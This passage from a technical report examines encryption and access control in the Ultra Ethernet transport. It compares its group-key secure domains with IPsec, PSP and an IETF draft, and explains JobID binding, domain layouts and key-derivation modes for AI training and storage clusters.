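In a job with 10,000 endpoints, IPsec requires each endpoint to store two security associations, one for each direction, for each of its 9,999 peers. At 256 bytes each, the figure from Google's calculation, these 19,998 entries take up about 5.1 megabytes per endpoint. The whole job has 49,995,000 pairs of endpoints and nearly 100 million keys.

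With PSP and one connection per pair, an endpoint needs only its device key to receive data, but it still needs 9,999 keys to send data. At 256 bits each, those keys take up about 320 kilobytes. If every endpoint serves two processes and each process has its own connection to every remote process, an endpoint needs 39,996 keys to send data.

With a group key, each endpoint stores one 256-bit (32-byte) key for both sending and receiving, whether the group has ten endpoints or 10,000. An endpoint in several secure domains needs a key for each, plus a second key for any domain that is changing its key.

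| Scheme | Keys for sending | Keys for receiving | Effect of adding one peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec, one association per direction | 9,999 | 9,999 | One more of each |
| PSP, one connection per pair | 9,999 | 1 device key | One more sending key |
| Group key | 1 domain key | The same domain key | None |

This comparison leaves out the packet counters. As sRDMA's figures show, counters are still needed when keys are derived, and a receiver that rejects replayed packets may have to store some state for each sender.

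IPsec's memory needs are not prohibitive at this size. Singhvi and colleagues calculate that Falcon would need a 4.8-megabyte packet buffer at 800 gigabits a second, and they consider such buffers feasible on the chip. However, if a million endpoints all communicated with each other, IPsec would need about 512 megabytes on every adapter.

Setting up the keys may be the bigger burden. IPsec would have to establish nearly 100 million keys before every endpoint in a 10,000-endpoint all-to-all job could communicate with every other. A domain manager would only have to deliver one shared key to the 10,000 endpoints. But many jobs need far fewer pairs. In a ring allreduce, for example, each endpoint communicates directly with only two neighbours, so setting up pairwise keys would take little work.

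### What a group key gives up

If endpoints A and B share a key that nobody else holds, endpoint C cannot read or forge their packets. With a group key, any member can read or forge another member's packets, even if each sender has its own derived packet key.

If keys are pairwise, an attacker who takes over one of the 10,000 endpoints gets the keys for 9,999 of the 49,995,000 pairs, or 0.02 percent. With a group key, the attacker gets the key for all of them, but still needs access to the other endpoints' packets to read their traffic.

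Removing a member is also harder with a group key, because the domain manager has to give all 9,999 remaining endpoints a new key. With pairwise keys, those endpoints can delete the keys they shared with the removed member. The domain manager is also a target, because it handles the key for the whole group. PSP has no group-wide secret, and an attacker who managed to extract one adapter's device key could decrypt only traffic sent to that adapter.

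How much this matters depends on the job. In a training run, the endpoints normally run one owner's job and already share most of their results. Pairwise keys would limit what a compromised endpoint could read and which endpoints it could impersonate, but it could still ruin an allreduce by contributing false numbers, because the other members have to trust its data.

If all clients of a storage server shared a single key, customers could decrypt each other's traffic. UET has a separate client-server mode for servers with clients from different customers.

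Group keys can separate traffic more finely than pairwise keys. An IPsec key for two machines covers every job that runs between their addresses, while a group key can cover a single job on thousands of machines. IPsec therefore better limits the damage from a compromised machine, while a job's group key better separates that job's traffic from other jobs on the same machines. A key for each connection can do both, but again requires storing and distributing many keys.

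### An IETF draft with derived keys

IPsec may eventually offer group keys too. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes deriving packet keys from a shared root key. EESP is a proposed successor to the packet format that IPsec uses for encryption. The authors, who work for Huawei and China Mobile, cite PSP and Ultra Ethernet's TSS as models.

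In simplified form, the draft computes

data key = KDF(master secret, label, context)

where the master secret comes from one or more root keys. The context contains an identifier for the group, an identifier for the device or connection, an epoch and, where necessary, the direction of the traffic. The receiver takes these values from the packet and its own configuration, then computes the key it needs. It may keep recently used keys in a cache, but it doesn't have to store one for every sender.

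One of the draft's main examples is a supercomputing job whose participants all trust each other. Each job could have its own root key, much as a job can have its own secure domain in Ultra Ethernet. The draft also covers pools of network adapters that share a root key, so that one adapter can take over another's connection without first copying the connection's keys.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that, as in other group-key designs, a stolen root key exposes every key that endpoints can derive from it. They leave each deployment to weigh replay protection against the memory it needs. If several senders use the same root key, the inputs also have to include a value unique to each sender.

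The July 2026 draft is still far from a working standard. It does not choose a KDF or fix the exact layout of the new fields, and it expires on 4 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. An operator cannot yet buy adapters on the basis of this draft, whereas the Ultra Ethernet specification already defines the formats and key derivations that an adapter needs for TSS.

### The options compared with TSS

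| Option | Where it encrypts | Who holds the keys | What a key covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | On each cable; switches can read the data | The devices at the two ends of the cable | All traffic on the cable | Inavolu and Hasan describe line rate but give no measurements |
| IPsec with RoCEv2 | From one machine's adapter to the other's | The two machines | Traffic between two IP addresses | Diamond measured nearly 86 gigabits a second on a 100-gigabit adapter |
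| PSP | From adapter to adapter | The sender stores the key and the receiver derives it | One connection | Hardware saves 0.5 percent of Google's processing power; no separate figure for RDMA |
| sRDMA | From adapter to adapter | Both ends of a connection, or all holders of a protection-domain key | One connection or protection domain | 16-byte header |
| Bedrock | Nowhere | Nobody; the switch checks ports and queue pairs | Not applicable | Requests took 3.2 percent longer in the benchmark |
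| IETF draft | Between endpoints | All holders of the root key | A group, which can be one job | No measurements |
| TSS | From endpoint to endpoint | The members of the secure domain and its manager | A secure domain, which can be one job | 28 or 32 bytes per packet |

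## Deciding which endpoints share a key

A secure domain is a set of endpoints that use a shared secret to encrypt and authenticate their traffic to each other. Anyone setting up TSS has to decide early which endpoints go into which domain, because any endpoint with a domain's group key can read and forge all the traffic in it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium documents four layouts, only one of which gives each job its own domain.

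### Identifiers and the domain manager

Every packet that TSS protects carries a 24-bit secure domain identifier (SDI), which the receiving adapter uses to find the key. SDIs must be unique within the reachable network. The adapter needs the SDI before it can decrypt the packet, so it is sent unencrypted. If each job has its own domain, someone who captures packets can work out from the SDIs and IP addresses which endpoints run the same job, but not what they send.

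Each member of a domain also needs a secure source identifier (SSI), a 32-bit number that is unique within the domain. The operator can instead use the endpoint's IP address, which saves four bytes per packet, if no two members have the same address. An endpoint can have a different SSI in each of its domains.

The secure domain management entity, or domain manager, runs the domains. Its duties are:

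- creating domains and assigning their SDIs
- admitting endpoints and assigning their SSIs
- distributing keys and other security settings
- advancing the epoch, a number that helps to keep nonces unique
- coordinating key changes
- removing endpoints

The domain manager can be a separate service or part of the software that launches jobs. UET assumes a single administrative authority for the whole network, so in practice one operator controls all the domains. The specification does not define how the manager communicates with endpoints, checks that they are genuine or generates keys, so a vendor or operator has to supply these mechanisms. An intruder who passed a weak check would receive a valid key.

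### JobIDs and SDIs

The JobID and the SDI are both 24-bit numbers, and it is easy to assume that they mean the same thing. They have different purposes:

| | JobID | SDI |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | A job | A group of endpoints that communicate under a shared secret |
| What the receiver uses it for | Deciding whether a request may touch a buffer | Finding the key |
| Who assigns it | A privileged service, such as the job launcher | The domain manager |
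| Where it is in the packet | In the semantics header, normally encrypted | In the TSS header, always readable |

The specification defines no numerical relationship between JobID and SDI. An operator could give a job the same number for both, run fifty jobs under one SDI, or let one job use several SDIs. Encryption is therefore job-scoped only if the operator defines the secure domains that way, even when TSS is enabled across the whole cluster.

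UET keeps the JobID separate from the SDI so that a server doesn't have to check which jobs belong to a domain. A storage server may have thousands of clients from different jobs in one domain, and checking their JobIDs against the domain's SDI would require a list that grew with every new client. Instead, the sending adapter controls which jobs may use which SDI.

Each domain also has its own settings, including the cipher, how endpoints derive packet keys and how much of each packet stays readable. Jobs that need different settings therefore need different domains. An operator can also run some jobs without TSS, since an endpoint has to support protected and unprotected services at the same time.

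### The four documented layouts

In the simplest layout, the domain manager creates a domain for one job, and every endpoint that runs the job uses the domain's SDI. Each of these endpoints holds a key that can decrypt all the job's traffic, which endpoints outside the domain can't read. This suits a training run whose owner doesn't trust the cluster's other users. When the last process finishes, the operator can delete the domain, or keep it so that the next run starts faster. Keeping it is sensible only if the next run has the same owner or the manager installs a new key first.

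Several jobs can also share one domain. Every endpoint in the domain can then decrypt the traffic of all the jobs, including those it doesn't run. The consortium intends this layout for jobs that don't need isolation from each other. For example, a research team that launches hundreds of short experiments a day could set up one domain for all of them instead of one for each.

Neither layout isolates the processes inside a domain from each other, as the specification states. If two users' processes run in the same domain, a packet from one user passes the other's integrity check, and only the JobID and the memory key then limit which buffers the packet can reach. Ordinary programs cannot read the domain key because the adapter keeps it in a protected area, but this protection depends on every adapter and driver in the domain being trustworthy.

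The client-server layout is meant for services such as storage. The server holds one secret key, and each client receives a different key derived from it. A client can decrypt the packets the server sends to it but not another client's traffic, while the server can decrypt everything. Clients can't use the domain to talk to each other because they don't have each other's keys. As in Google's PSP, the server recomputes each client's key instead of storing it.

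Hoefler and colleagues write that all members of a domain use the same key. That description fits the first two layouts but not this one, where each client shares a secret only with the server. Unlike PSP, which has one secret for the whole adapter, UET uses the SDI to select the secret, so one adapter can run several services with unrelated keys.

The fourth layout is for function-as-a-service workloads, in which customers send requests to shared machines instead of renting their own. The consortium's example is an inference system whose accelerators serve different models for different tenants. The specification suggests only that the operator can use client-server mode. Each tenant's front end would then be a client, and the inference service would be the server. Tenants could not read each other's prompts on the network, but the service could read all of them. A model spread over several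 endpoints would need another domain for the traffic among them, and all the tenants' data would pass through that domain under one key.

These rules come from version 1.0.1 of the specification. The table of contents in the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) still lists the same four use cases.

### A cluster with two training jobs and two services

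A small example cluster has 14 endpoints. Training job A runs on endpoints 1 to 6, and training job B, which has a different owner, runs on endpoints 5 to 10, so endpoints 5 and 6 serve both jobs. Endpoint 11 belongs to a storage server that both jobs use. Endpoint 12 belongs to an inference server that loads its models from the same storage server. Endpoints 13 and 14 are the front ends of two tenants who send prompts to the inference server.

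The operator creates four domains: SDI 101 for job A, SDI 102 for job B, SDI 103 for storage and SDI 104 for inference. The first two use a group key, and the other two use the client-server layout.

| Endpoints | Role | SDI 101 (job A) | SDI 102 (job B) | SDI 103 (storage) | SDI 104 (inference) | Keys per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Job A | Group key | – | Client key | – | 2 |
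| 5–6 | Jobs A and B | Group key | Group key | Client key | – | 3 |
| 7–10 | Job B | – | Group key | Client key | – | 2 |
| 11 | Storage server | – | – | Server key | – | 1 |
| 12 | Inference server | – | – | Client key | Server key | 2 |
| 13–14 | Tenants' front ends | – | – | – | Client key | 1 |

No endpoint stores more than three keys, and the 14 endpoints store 27 in total. The storage server has 11 clients but stores only one key. The adapter's key database has two key slots for every domain, to fit the extra key during a key change.

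Job A uses SDI 101 for training and SDI 103 for storage, but the specification only requires an adapter to support one SDI per JobID. On an adapter that supports only one, job A's processes would need a second JobID for their storage traffic, which the adapter would also have to support.

Endpoints 5 and 6 also each use one client key for both jobs' storage traffic, because a client in the storage domain is an endpoint, not a job. The encryption therefore does not separate job A's files from job B's on these endpoints, and the server has to rely on the JobID. The operator could instead create a separate storage domain for each job, but endpoints 5 and 6 would then store four keys each, and the storage server would need an additional server key.

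### What it costs to merge the two jobs

Suppose the operator now moves jobs A and B into a single domain to simplify administration. The new domain contains endpoints 1 to 10. Endpoints 5 and 6 each store one key fewer than before. The other eight training endpoints store as many keys as before, because each replaces one group key with another. The cluster's total falls from 27 keys to 25, which saves 64 bytes, and it uses one fewer SDI.

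Merging the domains also lets more endpoints read each job's traffic. An attacker who wants job A's group key could extract it from any of the ten endpoints in the merged domain, instead of only the six in job A's separate domain. Job B's key would likewise be exposed at all ten. An attacker who fully controls endpoint 9 could also use the merged key to send a packet with job A's JobID and a valid tag. With separate domains, endpoint 9 has no key that would get such a packet past the checks at job A's endpoints.

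An ordinary user of job B gains much less from the merger. If endpoint 9's adapter and driver work correctly, they let this user's processes send only with their assigned JobIDs, so requests for job A's memory fail. Merging mainly removes the protection that would remain if an endpoint were compromised.

The merged jobs also share some failures. If one of job A's endpoints has the wrong key, its packets fail the integrity check wherever they arrive. To limit forgery attempts, an endpoint that counts too many such failures has to drop all packets in that domain. On endpoints 5 and 6, this would also stop job B's training traffic, and a training job usually can't continue without two of its endpoints. Changing the key to remove an endpoint from job A would also require job B to change keys.

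The saving does not grow with the size of the jobs. If two jobs use 4,096 endpoints each and share none, merging them saves no stored keys and doubles the number of endpoints from which an attacker could steal the key to either job. Merging makes more sense when the jobs have the same owner, when they start and stop too often to justify separate domains, or when the adapters cannot support enough domains. Two jobs that only need to exchange some data could keep their own domains and use an additional shared one for that traffic, if their adapters allow a job several SDIs.

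### How an endpoint joins a domain

An endpoint joins when the domain manager gives it an SSI and the domain's security settings. The specification also describes how this information gets into the adapter on the endpoint's machine:

1. A privileged program, such as the job launcher, passes the security settings to the adapter's kernel driver. They include the SDI, the SSI, the cipher and the key mode, but no key.
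2. The key arrives in a separate message. The driver can request it from a privileged program, which contacts the key management system, or the system can send it without a request.
3. The driver installs the key in the adapter.
4. The domain manager makes sure that every member has the current settings before any of them may send.

The consortium defines a Linux interface for messages to and from the driver, so that one management program can work with adapters from several vendors. It has proposed this interface to the Linux developers and expects it to change during their review. A message to the driver can contain the key in raw form or "wrapped", meaning encrypted under another key. On its way to the adapter, a raw key passes through the machine's ordinary memory, where compromised system software could copy it.

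The wait in the last step prevents a confusing failure. If endpoint 1 starts sending before endpoint 2 has the key, endpoint 2 drops the packets without replying. Endpoint 1 treats this as network loss, so it resends the packets and may eventually give up the connection. This can also disrupt other domains if their traffic shares the same connection state. However, waiting means a job with 10,000 endpoints can't begin until the slowest one is ready, which is one reason to keep a domain between runs.

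An endpoint that restarts and loses its packet counter must contact the manager before it sends again, since it might otherwise repeat a nonce.

### How many domains an adapter supports

A 24-bit SDI allows about 16.8 million values, but an adapter has room for far fewer domains. Each adapter has a limit called maxSDI. The domain manager collects this figure from all the endpoints and chooses a range of consecutive SDIs that suits them all. If the range starts at a number called baseSDI, the permitted values are

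baseSDI, baseSDI + 1, …, baseSDI + maxSDI − 1

The manager can place the range almost anywhere, but it can't use zero, which the consortium excluded for consistency with IPsec and PSP.

The specification describes one range for the whole network, so the adapter with the lowest limit determines how many domains can exist at once. Suppose most of a cluster's adapters support 1,024 domains but a few older ones support only 64, so the common range has 64 SDIs. With one domain for storage and one for inference, 62 remain for jobs, even if no endpoint belongs to more than three domains. To run a 63rd isolated job, the operator would have to wait for a domain to become free, put two other jobs in the same domain or replace the older adapters.

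Two 256-bit key slots for each of 1,024 domains take only about 66 kilobytes, although each entry also contains settings. An operator who plans one domain per job should compare the vendor's maxSDI with the largest number of jobs that will run on the network at once, plus the shared services.

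## Tying a process to its job and its secure domain

In the example cluster, endpoint 5 runs processes of both training jobs, so its adapter holds the keys for SDI 101 (job A) and SDI 102 (job B). Suppose job B's owner writes a program that requests a packet with job A's JobID under SDI 101. If the adapter accepted the request, it would encrypt the packet with job A's key and add a valid tag. Other endpoints could not detect that the packet came from the wrong program. IPsec failed in the same way against the local user in NeVerMore.

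UET therefore also controls which identity each process can use:

1. A privileged service, such as the job launcher, assigns the JobID.
2. The adapter's kernel driver records which process and service may use it, and may also record the secure domain.
3. The sending adapter makes sure that every packet carries a JobID and an SDI that its process may use.
4. The receiving endpoint checks the JobID before it gives the packet access to a buffer.
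5. The receiving endpoint also checks that the packet's secure domain may reach the service to which the packet is going. This is the binding check.

A service here is a set of queues and buffers that a program opens for one purpose, such as exchanging training results or reading from storage. One process can have several services.

### Three ways to assign a JobID

The launcher can register a JobID with the driver when it starts a job. Suppose job A has JobID 7001 and one of its processes has operating-system process ID 4120. The launcher sends the driver both IDs and the name of a service. If it leaves the name empty, the JobID applies to all the process's services. The message can also contain the security settings for secure domain SDI 101.

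These records can remain after the process exits. Linux reuses process IDs, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium makes removing a record optional. If process 4120 exits and its record remains, a later process with the same ID, perhaps one belonging to another user, could inherit job A's identity. The launcher or driver should therefore delete the record when the process ends.

Version 1.0.1 of the specification also gives two lengths for the service name. The table of parameters allows 136 bits, enough for 16 characters and a terminator, but the accompanying code allows 64 characters. If a launcher and a driver use different lengths, they could associate the same record with different services.

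Alternatively, the process can obtain its JobID when it opens a service:

1. The program's UET library sends the driver the endpoint's IP address, the process ID and the service name.
2. The driver passes the request to a privileged program on the same machine.
3. The privileged program consults the cluster's provisioning system and returns the JobID and address details, with security settings if the service needs them.
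4. The driver programs the adapter to accept this JobID from the process and to use the right secure domain.
5. The driver returns the JobID and address details to the library but withholds the security settings.

On Linux, the driver must accept these answers only from a process running as root, because otherwise any user could answer a request with another job's JobID. With this method the launcher does not need to know process IDs in advance, but processes cannot open services while the provisioning system is down.

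A process can have several JobIDs, for example if it is a server for several client jobs. If the launcher has registered just one JobID and the provisioning system later returns a different one, the later JobID should take precedence.

The remaining method is a fallback for processes whose JobID the library cannot determine in either of these ways. If the operator has enabled it, all such processes get the JobID 16,777,215, the highest 24-bit number. The library reads the process's rank from an environment variable and must refuse to open the service if the variable is missing. This requirement does little to restrict access, since users can normally set environment variables for their own programs.

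The fallback is convenient on a test machine with no job launcher but risky on a shared cluster. If the launcher fails to register two users' jobs, both get the same JobID, and a JobID check can no longer tell them apart. This also conflicts with the consortium's rule that jobs able to reach each other must have different JobIDs unless they are allowed to communicate. Operators of shared clusters should leave the fallback off, so that a job can't start if its registration fails. If they need the fallback for testing, they should at least block JobID 16,777,215 from all production secure domains.

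### What the sending adapter enforces

A program can let the UET library supply its JobID, or it can specify the JobID itself. A program with several JobIDs selects one through the destination address it uses. In every case, a privileged part of the system must insert the JobID into the packet or check that the process may use it. The consortium requires this part to have the highest level of privilege in the reachable network.

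The same rule applies to the packet's source address, which some configurations use to identify the sender within a secure domain. A program that could choose its own source address could pretend to run on another endpoint.

The operating system could perform these checks if the operator trusts it, but the Ultra Ethernet Consortium warns that checking each message in host software may be too slow. In practical designs, the driver will therefore probably program the rules once, and the adapter will apply them to every packet.

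Virtual machines need further protection because each has its own kernel, which a customer may control. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, must therefore be the only software that can change the settings protecting the JobID and source address. Where the provisioning system can reach the adapter directly, the consortium recommends that only that system control the settings, so that an attacker who takes over the hypervisor still cannot change them.

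The adapter must also prevent a program from using any SDI that the operator has not assigned to it, and must be able to limit each SDI to particular JobIDs. On endpoint 5, for example, it would accept the pairs (7001, SDI 101) and (7002, SDI 102) but reject (7002, SDI 101).

These rules do not cover the sender's rank. Packets used to match messages to waiting receive buffers carry a rank number, but the specification lets ordinary software assign it. A process can therefore impersonate another process in its job. This is consistent with the lack of isolation inside a job, but programs should not use the rank as proof of who sent a message.

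### What the receiving endpoint checks

How the receiving endpoint uses the JobID depends on how the sender addresses the packet. With relative addressing, which UET uses mainly inside a job, process numbers start at zero within the job. If job A has eight processes per machine and machines are also numbered from zero, its rank 33 is process 1 on machine 4. Another job can also have a process 1 on that machine, so the endpoint needs the JobID to find the right one.

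A job B program can put any process number and memory key in its request, but its adapter only lets it send with JobID 7002. The receiving endpoint then looks for the process in job B, so the program cannot address job A's memory. If the endpoint has no job B processes, it can return an error indicating that it did not find the JobID.

Absolute addressing numbers processes across the whole machine, regardless of job. This suits a storage server that clients from many jobs need to find at a known address. Since the JobID is not part of the address, the endpoint has to check it separately for each buffer. An adapter must let programs open a buffer to exactly one JobID or to any JobID.

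An adapter that only checks whether a JobID is on its list of active jobs does not meet the requirement. Endpoint 5 has both 7001 and 7002 on its list, so this check would let job B access job A's buffers.

Programmers can also turn off the check by accident. Programs use UET through libfabric, a common programming interface for fast networks, and the way they register memory determines who can reach it under absolute addressing:

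| How the program registers memory | Which jobs can access it |
|---|---|
| `fi_mr_regattr`, with the JobID attached to the service | Only that JobID |
| `fi_mr_regattr`, with a JobID from the program's address list | Only that JobID |
| `fi_mr_regattr`, with the JobID left to the library | Any JobID |
| Any other registration function | Any JobID |

The third row is easy to overlook. If a program leaves the JobID to the library, only its own job can send messages to its receive buffers, but any job can access the memory that the program registers for remote reads and writes. A developer who has tested only the receive buffers could wrongly conclude that the registered memory is protected too.

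When memory is open to any JobID, the memory key is the main remaining obstacle, and it may be easy to guess. The key field has 48 bits, but UET lets applications choose their own keys, and the specification notes that using well-known values avoids the need to exchange keys. A shorter packet format leaves only 12 bits, or 4,096 possible values. Adapter makers can fill part of a longer key with random bits and check them on each access. They can also offer buffers that close after one use, which gives an attacker less time to guess.

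### The binding check

The binding check uses the SDI, so it catches some packets that pass the JobID check. Suppose an attacker has taken over endpoint 9, which runs only job B, and can put any JobID in its packets. The attacker tries to write to job A's memory on endpoint 5 with a packet that carries JobID 7001. Endpoint 9 doesn't have job A's key, so the attacker encrypts the packet with job B's.

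Endpoint 5 also runs job B, so it has the key for SDI 102, and the packet passes the integrity check. The JobID is correct for job A's buffer. But the operator has bound job A's service to SDI 101, and this packet carries SDI 102, so endpoint 5 must drop it. Endpoints 1 to 4 would reject it earlier because they don't have the key for SDI 102.

By the same logic, a protected service should refuse unencrypted packets, which carry no SDI. This matters on endpoints that also run unprotected services.

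Endpoints report the two kinds of failure differently. If the JobID is wrong, the endpoint can return an error to the sender. If the binding check fails, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium forbids an error reply, so neither an attacker nor the owner of a misconfigured job receives an explanation. The misconfigured job's messages never complete, and the adapter eventually closes the connection. The receiving adapter counts these failures for each SDI, so an administrator has to look for the cause there, not on the sender.

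In the binding check, the receiver checks the JobID and the SDI separately against the destination but does not compare them with each other. The sending adapter enforces that pairing. When several jobs share one service and one secure domain, the receiver therefore depends on the sender's adapter to report the right JobID.

### Does this stop the local forgery found in RoCE?

The local user's attack in NeVerMore succeeded because a RoCE packet does not identify the sending queue pair. A UET program can also send to a destination that another user's program uses, but the packet carries a JobID that the sending program cannot choose freely. If the two users have different JobIDs and the victim's buffer accepts only the victim's JobID, the forged request fails.

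An adapter that enforces JobIDs stops a local user from impersonating another job even when TSS encryption is off, but an attacker on the network could still copy a JobID from a readable packet. TSS prevents this, but it could not stop the local user without JobID enforcement, so an operator who shares machines between users needs both.

The local user could still succeed in a few situations:

- The attacker and victim have the same JobID, because they belong to one job or both received the fallback number.
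- The victim's memory is open to any JobID, and the attacker knows or guesses the rest of the address.
- A stale record gives the attacker's process the victim's JobID.
- The adapter does not enforce the rules correctly.

The consortium says it drew on sRDMA and ReDMArk to prevent all documented attacks. The rules above address the weakness that NeVerMore exploited, but they are requirements and don't show how implementations perform in tests.

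### If an attacker controls the kernel or driver

The kernel driver configures the adapter with the JobIDs and SDIs each process may use, so an attacker who controls the driver can change these permissions. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium excludes this case from its threat model by assuming that an uncompromised privileged part of the system assigns JobIDs and security settings.

What the attacker can do depends mostly on which keys the adapter holds. On endpoint 5, the attacker could send as either training job. On endpoint 9, the attacker would have job B's group key and one client key for storage, but could not reach job A's training processes without job A's group key, as long as the other endpoints carried out the binding check.

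The storage server is more exposed because it serves both jobs through SDI 103, and endpoint 9 has a valid client key for that domain. The attacker could send a storage request with job A's JobID, 7001, and encrypt it with endpoint 9's key. The request would pass the integrity check and the binding check, and the server would grant it access to any buffer open to job A.

The server could detect this by comparing the sender's SSI with a list of the endpoints that run each job, because the attacker could not use another client's SSI without that client's key. But UET does not require this comparison, and it would need the kind of growing list that the designers wanted to avoid. Giving each job its own storage domain would also stop the attack, because endpoint 9 would then have no key for job A's storage. Another option is to let only the provisioning system control the adapter's JobID settings,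 so that an attacker who takes over the host's kernel still cannot change them.

An attacker who controls the driver could also request keys for other domains. The key management system should therefore check which domains an endpoint belongs to before sending a key, even if the request comes from a normally trusted machine.

### How Linux might represent jobs and keys

*Ultra Ethernet driver introduction* (Aleksandrov, 2025) is a series of 13 patches sent to the Linux developers in March 2025, three months before the consortium published its specification. The patches contain a minimal driver that implements the packet delivery sublayer. They also include one file for jobs and several for Netlink, which Linux programs use to exchange configuration messages with the kernel.

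The patches were hard to discuss because the specification was unpublished. Jason Gunthorpe of NVIDIA objected that it was too early to plan Linux support before people could speak freely about what UET needed. A reply in *Ultra Ethernet driver introduction* (2025) offered to explain the concepts anyway and described the JobID as the answer to "who am I".

The developers also had to decide how jobs should relate to Linux's existing protection domains. A job's processes need to share a JobID while keeping their own memory registrations separate. One idea was to attach each job to a single protection domain, but that separation would be difficult if all the processes had to use the same domain.

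In April 2025, Hefty (2025), also of NVIDIA, suggested in the same thread that Linux separate the shared objects from the private ones:

| Object | Who can use it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Security key | Several processes | Encryption settings |
| Job | Several processes | The transport protocol and, for UET, the JobID; optionally an address and a security key |
| Job key | One protection domain | A reference to one job |
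| Memory region | One protection domain | The memory and, optionally, a reference to a job key |

Suppose a process of job A has a protection domain P, which contains a job key for JobID 7001. When another process writes to its memory, the adapter follows three links:

- from the receiving queue pair to P
- from JobID 7001 to the job key, and from there to P
- from the packet's memory key to the memory region, and from there to P, through the job key if the region has one

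The adapter allows the write if all three lead to the same protection domain and any job keys match. To send a packet, a program must name a job key in its own protection domain. A program in job B without a job key for 7001 could not send as job A, so the design would enforce the same rule as UET's JobID check. Hefty left open whether the adapter should also check job keys when a program uses its own local memory. A queue pair could accept requests from any job or only from jobs in its protection domain.

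The proposal fits UET's buffer rules well, since a memory region with a job key accepts one job and a region without a job key can accept several. It fits less well when a job uses several secure domains, because each job object has at most one security key. Linux might then need two job objects with the same JobID, for example one for training and one for storage.

Linux would also have to control who can create a job and who can use it, and it already has suitable tools for this. File permissions could limit creation to the launcher, which could then pass each process an open file descriptor, a handle that gives access to that job only.

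Aleksandrov posted the patches as a request for comments, and Hefty described a design without code, so neither shows which interface a current kernel contains. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) still has a section on a Linux interface, but according to the earlier version, the definitive interface will be in a Linux header file. Administrators can search their kernel's source for `ultraeth.h` and `ultraeth_nl.h`, the names Aleksandrov proposed, although the developers may have chosen others. An adapter vendor may also supply a driver with its own interface, and the launcher must then support that driver before it can register JobIDs.

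## Choosing a key mode and deriving the packet key

After checking a packet's JobID and secure domain, the sending adapter needs a key to encrypt it. It starts from the 256-bit key that it holds for the domain. Depending on the domain's key mode, it either encrypts with this key or first derives another one from it. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines three modes:

| Mode | Key that encrypts the packet | Support in TSS adapters |
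|---|---|---|
| Direct | The domain key itself | Mandatory |
| Cluster | A separate key for each sender, derived from the domain key | Recommended |
| Client-server | Separate keys for each client, derived from the server's key | Recommended |

The specification abbreviates the domain key as SDKi and the packet key as SDK, but the published examples label both SDK.

### Direct mode

In direct mode there is nothing to derive:

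packet key = domain key

The adapter looks up the key using the packet's SDI and association number, the bit that selects one of two domain keys during a key change.

Since all members encrypt with the same key, the nonce has to differ from sender to sender. The epoch and packet counter take up 64 of its 96 bits. The other 32 can hold an SSI or an IPv4 address, but not a 128-bit IPv6 address, so direct mode over IPv6 requires an SSI in every packet.

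Adapters also need a nonce mask, a 96-bit value that they XOR with the nonce before encryption. An eavesdropper can read the counter in the packet but, without the mask, doesn't know the exact nonce the cipher used. In the two modes other than direct mode, the derivation produces the mask along with the key. In direct mode, each endpoint stores the mask with the domain's settings, and sender and receiver must have the same one. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's clarification in version 1.0.3 concerns this mask.

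### Cluster mode

Cluster mode gives each sender its own packet key:

packet key = KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch || rekey value || source)

The sign || means the values are joined end to end. "U1" is a fixed label that keeps these keys distinct from keys derived for other purposes. The source is the sender's SSI or IP address. The rekey value consists of bits from the sender's packet counter, so the packet key changes as the counter advances. If the operator turns off automatic rekeying, the rekey value is zero.

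To send a packet to endpoint 2 in the example cluster's job A, endpoint 1 derives its packet key and encrypts the packet. Endpoint 2 reads the epoch, counter and source from the unencrypted part of the packet, derives the same key from its own copy of the domain key and decrypts the packet.

If an attacker changes the source in the packet, endpoint 2 derives a different key and the integrity check fails. The same happens if the domain uses IP addresses instead of SSIs and a network device rewrites the sender's address in transit.

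### Client-server mode

A server in this mode has a secret key that its clients do not have. It derives one key for packets that it sends to a client and another for packets that it receives from that client:

server to client: KDF(server key, "U2", epoch || 0 || destination)

client to server: KDF(server key, "U1", epoch || 0 || source)

The last input identifies the client in both formulas, since the client is the destination in one and the source in the other. The zero replaces the rekey value because this mode doesn't support automatic rekeying.

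A client receives its key material ready-made and uses it in direct mode. The consortium does not specify whether the server or the domain manager delivers this material. If the domain manager does, it must know which endpoint is the server.

### What speaks for each mode

A training job with its own domain, or several jobs sharing one, can use any of the modes. In practice the choice is between direct and cluster mode, since client-server mode doesn't let clients communicate with each other.

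Direct mode is simpler because the adapter needs no derivation hardware and the endpoints have fewer settings to agree on. It is also the only mode an operator can count on, because the specification doesn't require adapters to support the other two. Each adapter has to report which modes it supports, and a domain can use cluster mode only if all its members support it, so one older adapter in a job can force the whole domain into direct mode.

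Hoefler and colleagues describe cluster mode as optimized for distributed communication. One advantage is that it spreads packets over many keys, which matters because AES-GCM is secure only for a limited number of packets under one key. If 10,000 endpoints send at the same rate in direct mode, their shared key encrypts 10,000 times as many packets each second as any one packet key would in cluster mode.

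Cluster mode also limits the damage from a repeated nonce, which lets an attacker forge any packet under the same key. If a faulty endpoint repeats a nonce, the attacker can forge packets from every member of the domain in direct mode, but only from that endpoint in cluster mode, and only until its packet key changes.

An attacker who obtains one sender's packet key, for example through a fault in the encryption hardware, can't use it to work out the domain key or another sender's key, because the derivation can't be reversed. This protection holds only if the domain key stays secret.

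Cluster mode still depends on the domain manager giving each endpoint a different SSI. If two endpoints have the same SSI, they derive the same packet key and use the same identifier in their nonces. Both start counting packets from zero, so they repeat each other's nonces almost immediately. Direct mode has the same weakness.

For a large training job, cluster mode is the better choice if all the adapters support it. Direct mode is reasonable for a small or short-lived domain, or for a first test of whether adapters from different vendors can exchange encrypted packets. Client-server mode suits storage and other shared services. In a talk on Ultra Ethernet, Hoefler's research group at ETH Zurich lists rekeying and per-client keys as the uses of key derivation, with a constant amount of key storage at each endpoint (SPCL, 2025).

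### How the adapter derives a key

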